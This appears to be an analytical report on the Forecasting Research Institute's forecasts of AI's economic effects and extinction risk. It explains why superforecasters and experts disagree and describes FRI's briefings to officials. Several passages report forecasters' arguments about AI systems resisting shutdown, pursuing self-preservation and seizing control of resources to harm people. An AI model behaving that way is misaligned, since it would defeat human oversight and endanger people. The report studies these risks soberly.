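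The estimated relative effect of a safeguard is more trustworthy than the probabilities themselves. An expert who overestimates every risk tenfold will still give the right percentage reduction, because the same error affects the estimates with and without the safeguard and cancels out. That may be enough for an official choosing between safeguards, but one deciding whether the danger justifies their cost also needs to know how large the risk is.

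Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind the forecast, though not the forecast itself. They can place suspicious orders with DNA companies, with official permission, and count how many get through. They can also pay people to try to jailbreak a model, or repeat Active Site's trial with newer systems. FRI's forecasters have so far faced two such checks and got both wrong, and nobody yet knows which error matters more. They expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a test, which suggests that their estimates of the risk from AI were too low. They also expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did, which suggests that those estimates were too high.

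## The survey of economists on AI and the economy

In October 2025, FRI and a group of academic economists began a survey on how AI would change growth, work and wealth in the United States, and how the government should respond. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports the results. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research both issued it as a working paper.

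Seven of the 15 authors give FRI as their affiliation, including Otto Kuusela, the joint first author. Karger and Tetlock list other employers but also help to lead FRI. The other six are at universities, among them Connacher Murphy, first author of the LEAP report. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, which is a Chicago Fed working paper. The bank does not edit these papers, and publishing them doesn't mean that it shares the opinions or forecasts in them.

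### Who answered

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues usually combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". The survey closed at the end of February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received $30 or $40 in total. The survey offered prizes only for the best written rationales, whereas LEAP also plans to reward accuracy.

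Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, describes the 69 economists as "leading", which overstates their prominence. The researchers invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. About 63% of the economists had never published in one of the discipline's five top journals, compared with 44% of those invited, and 60% were based in Europe, although the questions concerned the United States. To partly correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America.

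### The scenarios

Participants considered the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 that LEAP had used in its first wave. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The table gives each group's average probabilities.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
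| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The survey asked for the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts most often chose at the end of 2030. The answers are closer to the probability of the scenario itself than those to LEAP's disputed version, which asked about shares of panelists, but they still reflect respondents' views of the panel as well as of AI.

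The survey also showed participants the LEAP experts' forecast that 22.3% of panelists would choose "rapid" and 47.9% would choose "moderate". Participants were estimating the probability that each scenario would get the most votes, so someone certain of that split should have given "moderate" a probability of 100%. Participants may still have used the shares as a starting point.

### What economists expect

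For each economic measure below, participants gave one forecast based on their overall beliefs and one for each of the three scenarios. The table shows the economists' median forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario. Growth figures are yearly averages over the five years before the date shown. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

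| Measure | Latest figure | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Most of the economists expected AI to be much better by 2030 but the economy to grow about as fast as it does now. In their rationales, they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of power and chips.

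The economists' growth forecasts are still higher than most others. Of nine forecasts by government agencies and private bodies for the period up to 2030, eight lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. Karger and colleagues describe the expected fall in labor force participation as small and consistent with demographic change. That description fits 2030 better than 2050, when the economists' median is almost four percentage points below the 62.1% that the Congressional Budget Office projects.

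In the rapid scenario, the economists forecast large changes, but ones with precedents. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. An extra percentage point of annual growth also compounds, so by 2050 the economy would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast.

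The other groups expected more growth from rapid progress than economists did. Median forecasts for 2050 were 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. The paper's abstract gives "around 4%" because that figure pools economists with AI experts.

News reports often repeated the paper's estimate that rapid AI progress would cost about 10 million jobs. The estimate compares the economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, which were 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. Applied to about 270 million people, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million, which the researchers rounded down. The estimate counts people who would neither work nor look for work, so it is consistent with the economists' forecast of only 6% unemployment. Karger and colleagues caution that the two scenarios would differ in more than AI.

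The participation forecast also depends heavily on the weighting. Without weighting, the economists' median for 2050 in the rapid scenario would be 58% instead of 55%, and their growth forecast would be 4.0% instead of 3.5%. Both changes are small compared with the economists' uncertainty. Their median 80% ranges for that scenario run from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation.

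### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two people can forecast different growth rates because one expects faster AI progress, or because they disagree about how much the same progress would affect growth. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the combined forecasts into four parts to separate these two sources of disagreement.

Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Each is also unsure of these growth figures, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise. The table shows the shares of variance in this example and in the real economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030.

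| Source of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

The last share for A and B takes three steps to calculate:

- A thinks rapid progress four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast counts for four fifths of the combined forecast in that scenario: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% without rapid progress, so the gap between the scenarios is 5.36 points.
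- A's 40% and B's 10% each lie 15 points from their average of 25%. Their disagreement about AI therefore moves expected growth by 5.36 × 0.15, or about 0.80 points, in each direction.
- The square of 0.80 is about 0.65, which is 11% of the total variance of 6.05.

Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in the economists' forecasts, and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.3%. The pattern is similar for labor force participation, inequality, unemployment and household income. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the variance, though, comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists.

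The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for nearly all of the variance, about 5%, that a thread about the study attributes to disagreement about AI's capabilities. The thread is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is, even though this disagreement accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. A quarter of them put the chance at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. The disagreement accounts for so little because they expect rapid progress to make little difference to growth. Their figures imply a gap of only about one percentage point between the scenarios, compared with 5.36 for A and B. Even if the economists had disagreed about the chance of rapid progress as widely as A and B do,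 the same calculation would attribute only about 1% of the variance to it.

The method has two other weaknesses. It treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. Also, two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the second problem but think it minor, because participants who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, assuming better software and worse robots. That is reasonable for 2030 but less convincing for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030 and participants had to imagine the next 20 years for themselves.

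### Which policies each group supported

Participants also judged six policies. For five of these, the table gives the share of each group that wanted the government to adopt the policy with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers who leave jobs at high risk of automation | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
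| More generous unemployment insurance for such workers | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The sixth was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding up AI development. Karger and colleagues report that 55.8% of economists supported it. The economists expected it to raise growth by 0.2 percentage points a year up to 2030, more than any other policy.

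Economists' support for a policy depended on more than how much they expected it to raise employment. They expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation by one percentage point in 2030, twice as much as retraining, yet they liked it least of all the policies. They expected better unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, but most supported it, some because it would protect people who lost their jobs.

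Each policy had its own funding source, which makes the answers harder to interpret. The basic income depended on a 15% tax on all goods and services, and economists who opposed it often objected to that tax. They might have supported the same payments with different funding.

The question about support did not assume any scenario, so the answers don't show what economists would want if AI advanced rapidly. Several wrote that automation might then outpace retraining. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Casselman something similar in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. He said that the US safety net helps people through temporary shocks, and that the shock from AI might be more permanent.

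### The same questions in LEAP

In February 2026 LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey. The table compares the medians. Computer scientists took part only in LEAP.

| | Economists, main survey | Economists, LEAP | Computer scientists, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| GDP growth in 2050, if rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Participation in 2050, if rapid | 55% | 55% | 50% |
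| Wealth of the richest 10% in 2050, if rapid | 80% | 80% | 84.7% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as those in the main survey did, but expected similar effects from it. The paper's appendix suggests that the two samples may differ, or that views may have changed over time, since some people answered the main survey four months earlier. Either way, the comparison supports the main finding in one respect, because LEAP's overall growth forecast for 2050 was only slightly higher, at 3.0% compared with 2.5% in the main survey.

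The computer scientists' forecasts suggest that the choice of experts matters more for the effects of rapid progress. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the main survey, compared with 23% in LEAP.

### Do economists underrate AI?

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. No group's median forecast in the survey comes near 30%, even in the rapid scenario.

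One of the superforecasters who took part thinks many of the forecasts are about ten times too low. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) gives this forecaster's answers from LEAP's February survey, which were a 49% chance of rapid progress and median growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The forecaster argues that population growth makes an economy grow, and that AI that can do human work is equivalent to very rapid population growth. Output would then be limited by how fast factories could build robots, and manufacturing can grow by well over 20% a year.

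Some economists in the survey pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. This is weaker evidence than usual, because the rapid scenario assumes a technology that also has no precedent. But the scenario requires only that AI cost no more than a human professional's salary, and companies would have little reason to adopt it quickly if it were barely cheaper than the people it could replace.

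The two sides also disagree about how quickly companies would adopt AI. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab told Casselman that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them. Bayesian Investor answers that capable AI could start new companies, run mostly by AI, that would displace the slow adopters. If so, the speed of adoption depends on what AI can do, and the survey's distinction between AI progress and its economic effects does not hold over longer periods.

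Participants in the survey saw graphs of past growth as they answered, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept forecasts too close to historical rates. The researchers also listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, before removing duplicates, but only 30 completed the survey. Bayesian Investor suspects that those who expected AI to have the largest effects were too busy to take part. That may be true, but LEAP's AI experts gave a median forecast of 6.0% growth in 2050 with rapid progress, not much above the 5.3% in this survey. Both samples would have to be badly unrepresentative for the typical AI expert to expect growth of 30%.

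Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, called the forecasts "the best set of estimates we have". The Forecasting Research Institute argues more modestly that precise predictions will eventually show whose judgement deserves more trust. This is a good reason to record economists' views even if they turn out to be wrong, but not a reason for officials to rely on them now.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether AI experts will prove more accurate than economists by 2030, but growth up to that year will be a weak test because both groups' median forecast is 2.5%. The result can show which individuals forecast well, but the two medians will be equally accurate. Forecasts that assume a scenario can be checked only if that scenario happens.

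### What has happened since

AI has continued to improve faster than most of FRI's forecasters expected, but Todd found no large effect on output or employment by October 2026. The economists predicted this, though it is only weak evidence against their critic, who did not expect the effects to become obvious until around early 2030.

Karger and colleagues report that labour force participation was 62% in February 2026, the last month of the survey, 0.6 points lower than in January 2025. The economists expected a fall of 1.6 points by 2030, which implies a slower decline. But ageing and immigration also affect the rate, and one month's figure is not enough to determine how much of the change is due to AI.

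The clearest signs of an effect are among young workers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, found a 13% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19%, but found no widespread displacement of workers. A Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

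The survey's short-run questions will soon provide a better check. Participants forecast US growth and productivity for the year to the end of 2026, and the yearly revenue of the largest AI company that December. When they answered, the last confirmed revenue figure was OpenAI's $10 billion.

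## Why superforecasters and experts gave different estimates

In 2022, the XPT's AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as its superforecasters did, even after months of argument. In FRI's later studies, experts and superforecasters largely agreed about how AI would change biological risk, and by 2026 superforecasters had come to expect AGI slightly earlier than experts did.

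The later studies asked different people different questions. The XPT's experts were volunteers, many connected to effective altruism. LEAP's experts come mainly from published lists and include economists and policy researchers, and the biosecurity panel drew partly on biology laboratories. The questions changed from extinction by 2100 to an epidemic in a single year and the date by which most panelists would accept that AGI exists. These changes may explain some of the apparent convergence. The best evidence that people changed their minds comes from LEAP's eighth wave, when panelists repeated a 2025 forecast of AI's effect on society. The superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did.

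### Selection: people who fear a risk go to work on it

Someone who expects AI to be harmless has little reason to spend a career preventing AI disasters, so specialists in AI risk would be more worried than equally well-informed outsiders even if everyone reasoned well. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the XPT's AI forecasts thought surveys add to this effect, because worried researchers are more likely to answer them. He expected the median estimate to fall if every AI expert answered.

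Another reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, suspected that personality also played a part. Superforecasters already spend their free time on forecasting tournaments, but joining one is unusual for an expert, and half of the XPT's experts dropped out. The experts who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas, such as humanity ending this century. He suggested testing this by giving participants a personality questionnaire and running the same tournament with academics who work on unrelated subjects.

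If selection explains the gap, specialists should be more worried than superforecasters about whatever they specialise in. Nuclear experts were more worried than superforecasters about nuclear risk, by about the same ratio as AI experts were about AI. The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, but this doesn't test the explanation, because the XPT did not recruit specialists in them. The biosecurity panel is evidence against selection, because its experts gave estimates close to the superforecasters' even though very few of those invited took part.

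Selection through effective altruism can't be the whole explanation either. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT experts' estimates were similar to those in earlier expert surveys, which made him less concerned about who had taken part. In one large survey of authors at a machine-learning conference, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Most of them had presumably chosen to build AI rather than guard against it. The survey's 2022 edition had a response rate of only 17%, though, so worried authors may be over-represented too.

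Even a strong selection effect would not show that the experts were wrong, because some of them may have entered the field after good evidence persuaded them that the danger was real.

### Base rates and mechanisms

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened) and then adjust it. The experts more often started from a mechanism, such as an AI system that resists being switched off, and asked what could stop it.

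Karger described this kind of contrast in FRI's debate between sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, and people worried about AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the arrival of humans, which quickly led to the extinction of several other species. Both groups argued from history but disagreed about which past cases resemble AI.

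Historical data are of little help with that choice. titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are enough data on asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions to estimate the odds of very dangerous ones, but not how well humanity would respond. Analysts can also extrapolate from past deaths in terrorist attacks. Doing the same for AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that figure would apply only to the AI that exists now.

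If base rates explain the gap, it should be larger for risks with a weaker historical record. The XPT fits this well, since the groups gave nearly identical forecasts for natural causes and very different ones for AI. Nuclear war also fits, because people disagree about what its record means. Karger gives the example of whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. People who think it did will attribute the decades without nuclear war to luck, and others will see them as evidence of safety. The biosecurity result fits less well, because AI-assisted epidemics have no record either, although forecasters could start from natural epidemics and laboratory accidents.

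Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was almost 90 times their median for natural causes, so they must have given some weight to the proposed mechanisms rather than simply projecting the past forward. Forecasters who start by assuming slow change should also revise their forecasts when change turns out to be fast, and LEAP's superforecasters did.

### Expectations of AI progress

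Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the XPT, thought many of his colleagues had mistaken real progress for hype. Anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with a major breakthrough always predicted to be about 30 years away. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His team remained divided over whether AI would have a big impact this century, and he guessed that about half the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become.

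If he was right, the gap should shrink when everyone assumes the same progress. FRI tested this in a survey after the tournament, using two assumptions. One was that AGI exists by 2070. The other was that "transformative AI" exists by then, which FRI defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous yearly peak. The table gives FRI's reported medians of the respondents' forecasts. The first row covers extinction caused by AI, and the others cover extinction from any cause.

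| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Differences over timing account for roughly a fifth of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. In the same survey, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and AI experts gave it 20%. Multiplying these by the forecasts in the second row gives a 0.13% chance of AGI followed by extinction for superforecasters (0.13 × 1%) and 1.2% for experts (0.20 × 6%). The experts' figure is about nine times as high, close to the ratio in the first row. The chance they gave AGI was about 1.5 times as high, and the chance they gave extinction after AGI was six times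 as high. The split is approximate because these are group medians.

The ratio is lower for transformative AI because the experts gave a lower estimate, while the superforecasters gave 1% under both assumptions. Experts may have seen very fast growth as a sign that people still controlled the technology. When the date is moved to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate triples and the experts' rises much less, which suggests that superforecasters partly expected the same danger later. The sceptics in FRI's debate also came much closer to their opponents when the question covered a thousand years.

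Disagreement about near-term progress explains even less of the gap. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had compared the third of XPT participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median forecasts differed much on only a few short-run questions. Their disagreement was therefore mostly about the rest of the century, not the next few years.

LEAP's 2026 forecasts further weaken this explanation. Superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did in the XPT, but in LEAP they expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. The definitions and panels differ, so the size of the reversal means little, but slower timelines can no longer explain why superforecasters would be less worried than experts.

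### Society's response, and the difficulty of killing everyone

Much of the XPT's debate about extinction concerned the logistics of killing everyone. One team pointed out that humans are ingenious, adapt to huge changes and live all over the earth, including very remote places. Another argued that an AI would have no reason to exterminate people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea, who would pose no more threat to it than raccoons. A third expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to attack a hostile AI while it was still trying to gain control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories.

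The worried side replied that an AI would not have to hunt anybody down. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. One team also argued that caution by most developers would not be enough if a single careless one could build such a system.

The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only a small part of the gap, because the two groups disagreed about catastrophe as well as extinction. The AI experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from 5.6 to 7.9 accounts for only about a sixth of the extinction gap. Some forecasters did apply the same argument to catastrophe, because killing 10% of humanity is also hard.

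Disagreement about how society would respond seems to matter more. Superforecasters were more confident than experts that people would keep AI away from critical systems, that laws would arrive in time, and that researchers would learn to make AI pursue human goals. One team wrote that its optimists expected regulation to develop once AI became a risk, while its pessimists "did not seem to think that regulation was possible". In FRI's debate, sceptics and worried participants gave almost the same chance of very powerful AI by 2100, yet their estimates of existential catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. The sceptics also thought it about five times as likely that society would have such AI but not use it widely.

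Karger suspects that these are partly disagreements about how fragile the world is, not just about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological risks, as we would expect if that were true. Karger also mentions another possible reason for the correlation, which is that AI could make nuclear war and engineered diseases more likely, so a person worried about AI should worry about those too.

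The later studies provide some support for the idea that the two groups differed because they disagreed about AI progress and society's response. In the biosecurity study, FRI specified what AI could do and which safeguards governments had adopted, which left less room for those disagreements, and the two groups gave similar answers. But the question was also about a smaller disaster in a much nearer year, and either change could have produced the agreement even if the scenarios had no effect.

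In LEAP's ninth wave, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system by 2030. The two groups no longer seem to disagree about whether governments will act at all, though they may still disagree about whether government action would work.

### Time, incentives and distrust

Many XPT participants blamed the gap on poor debate. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, thought strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. He also thought experts tended to overrate the risks and superforecasters tended to underrate them.

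Poor debate can explain why the gap lasted, but the AI experts' median was already twelve times the superforecasters' in the private forecasts participants gave before joining a team. FRI's later debate among a smaller group also had little effect, and Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of it would have brought agreement. Nobody has tried that, but the extra hours did little, which counts against a lack of time as the reason the gap lasted.

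Weak incentives are a more plausible cause, because nobody could earn money by being right about 2100. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirmation when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. If so, forecasters should disagree more about distant dates than near ones. At longer horizons, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction was wider in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. A gap in percentage points is always small when both groups think an event nearly impossible, so its growth is weak evidence that distant deadlines made people careless.

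### Tiny probabilities

People seldom need to distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, and many may do it badly. FRI's clearest evidence of this comes from its survey of 912 college graduates. The median forecast for extinction from AI fell by a factor of about 600,000 when people answered in odds instead of percentages and saw a list of known probabilities. The list ran from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

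FRI changed the format and added the list at the same time, so the result can't show which change mattered. A reader of FRI's announcement proposed testing them separately, by showing one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If the second group still gave high estimates, the list, not the format, would be responsible for the drop in FRI's result.

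The answers in odds are not necessarily better than the percentages. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger also described an experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, that tests different ways of asking about rare events whose true frequency is known. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways produce more accurate answers than others.

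Trouble with small probabilities could explain the gap only if it affected experts and superforecasters differently, and there are signs that it did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 31 answers of exactly zero across four XPT questions about extinction, 25 of them from superforecasters. A forecast of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, which few of them can have intended. But these zeros were a small share of the superforecasters' answers and would have had little effect on the median.

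Two other results suggest that trouble with small probabilities doesn't fully explain the experts' high estimates. The experts put the chance of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure, so they could use tiny probabilities when they thought them appropriate. The groups also disagreed nearly as much about an AI catastrophe, where the medians were 12% for experts and about 2% for superforecasters, and people use probabilities of that size all the time.

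The experiment casts doubt on how high both groups' estimates were. One reader wondered whether the median AI expert would have said 1 in 50,000 if FRI had asked for odds. Until someone tries the same change on experts and superforecasters, either group's figure could be far too high.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Superforecasters might also be less worried because they know less about the case for worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a similar pattern among AI experts. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied.

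The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw future AI as an agent that may come to protect itself and seek control. The least worried experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety research, such as "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including their own survival, whatever their final goals are.

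Many experts did not know the term, though the paper gives inconsistent figures. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. In the results, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

Field concludes that better communication about AI safety should begin with these concepts. That would reduce disagreement only if learning about them makes people worry. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry could explain their familiarity. Safety researchers were the most familiar with the concepts and the most concerned, but there were only about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field did the research.

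FRI's debate is a more direct test than the survey, which included no superforecasters. The sceptics in the debate spent weeks studying the case for worry, and their median forecast hardly moved. Lack of familiarity may explain why some machine-learning researchers dismiss the risk, but it doesn't explain well why these superforecasters did.

Field's results also show how much the answer depends on the choice of experts. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while industry staff averaged 3.57. About 42% of the sample thought AGI was too far away to worry about. A tournament that drew its experts mainly from industry might have found a much smaller gap between experts and superforecasters.

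### Which explanations survive

The best explanation of the 2022 gap is that superforecasters and experts disagreed about how society would respond to powerful AI. This accounts for most of the disagreement that remained when everyone assumed AGI, and it fits their agreement on biosecurity, where FRI specified the safeguards. Base rates help explain these views. People who have seen societies adapt to one new technology after another will expect them to adapt to AI too, unless they think AI is more like the arrival of a new species.

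Selection probably made the gap larger, but nobody can say by how much. Different expectations of AI progress explained a smaller part of it in 2022 and seem to explain none of it now. Poor debate and distant deadlines help explain why the gap persisted.

Superforecasters and experts may still disagree about extinction even though their AGI dates have converged. LEAP's medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 among superforecasters and by 2050 among experts. If each group still held the XPT's view of the chance of extinction by 2100 once AGI arrives, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the chance of AGI by about 2050 followed by extinction would be 0.4% for superforecasters and 2.4% for experts. Both figures are higher than the same groups' totals in the first row of the table above, and the experts' figure is still six times the superforecasters'. LEAP's experts are a broader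 group than the XPT's and may be less worried, which would make the true ratio smaller.

### The best case for each estimate

There is a case for the superforecasters' low figure even if AI progresses quickly. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to gain enormous power, turn it against people, defeat every attempt to stop it and kill even those who pose no threat. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that this is partly a forecast about conflict and weapons, which software developers have no special knowledge of. Superforecasters have proved their judgement on geopolitical questions, and they had seen the experts' estimates and arguments before settling on a lower number. They also had less of a professional stake in the answer.

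One argument for the experts' estimates is that AI has few useful precedents. Another reader replied that superforecasters do well in geopolitics because they grew up reading about it and can find clear comparisons, and that neither is true of AI. On the AI questions that have resolved, the experts' forecasts were more accurate. The superforecasters' 2022 figure also rested partly on a low probability of AGI, and LEAP's superforecasters now give a higher one.

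Not all good forecasters share the superforecasters' view. A reader of FRI's announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd, which both did very well in a 2023 contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that this was a tiny sample from overlapping communities. There is also a hint that safety work lags behind. One XPT team noted that forecasters in the 2022 Hypermind contest had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

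On this evidence, the superforecasters' 0.38% looks too low by their own reasoning, because AGI now seems much more likely this century than they assumed. The experts' 3% may be too high because of who took part. The truth need not lie between the two estimates, as Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He advises anyone using the numbers to work through a decision with each one. If the answer is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If the answer changes, as it did when Matt Clancy used the XPT's forecasts to estimate whether faster science is worth its risks, the decision-maker should be much less confident in the result.

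## Briefings to agencies and legislators

In April 2026, Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, gave the fullest public account of how the institute gets its forecasts to officials. He was replying to a critic who wanted funders to stop paying for forecasting. He wrote that FRI had given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for Congress; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI for the US government; and the UK's science and technology department. He also wrote that FRI had advised senior US national security officials and informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. He said most of the details were confidential.

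Rosenberg's strongest claim is about policies for managing dangerous AI capabilities, especially in biology, where he believes FRI's work has affected important decisions. He claims less about the three agencies. FRI has presented to them and stays in touch, and he stresses its potential to inform their decisions. He says elsewhere that FRI has informed research at "key" US and UK agencies, but doesn't say which. He names no legislators, though CBO's staff analyse policies for Congress.

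### What the public record shows

Independent evidence of these contacts is hard to find. CBO publishes the agendas of meetings at which outside economists comment on its work, and FRI does not appear on the *Panel of Economic Advisers Agenda for October 31 and November 7, 2025* (2025) or the *Panel of Economic Advisers Agenda for June 5, 2026* (2026). Both meetings covered subjects close to those in FRI's survey of economists. The first began with forecasts of total factor productivity, and the second included projections of the labour market as the population changes. An economist from the Chicago Fed, where Karger also works, spoke at the June meeting, but about consumer spending. A web search for an FRI presentation at CBO found none.

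A search for official mentions of contact between FRI and CAISI also found none. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to work with the centre, including through collaborations with non-profits. FRI could have responded, but the invitation isn't evidence that it did.

A search found no written evidence from FRI to the UK Parliament. The closest match is an exchange in Parliament's record of a House of Commons hearing. An MP asked whether AI was unusually hard to predict, and Professor Osborne replied that exercises with leading forecasters had proved that it was. He did not name FRI, and other groups have run such exercises.

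A web search found no response from FRI to the US government's public consultation on its AI Action Plan, held in February and March 2025. The search could easily have missed one, because NITRD, the federal office that helped to run the consultation, posted 10,068 responses.

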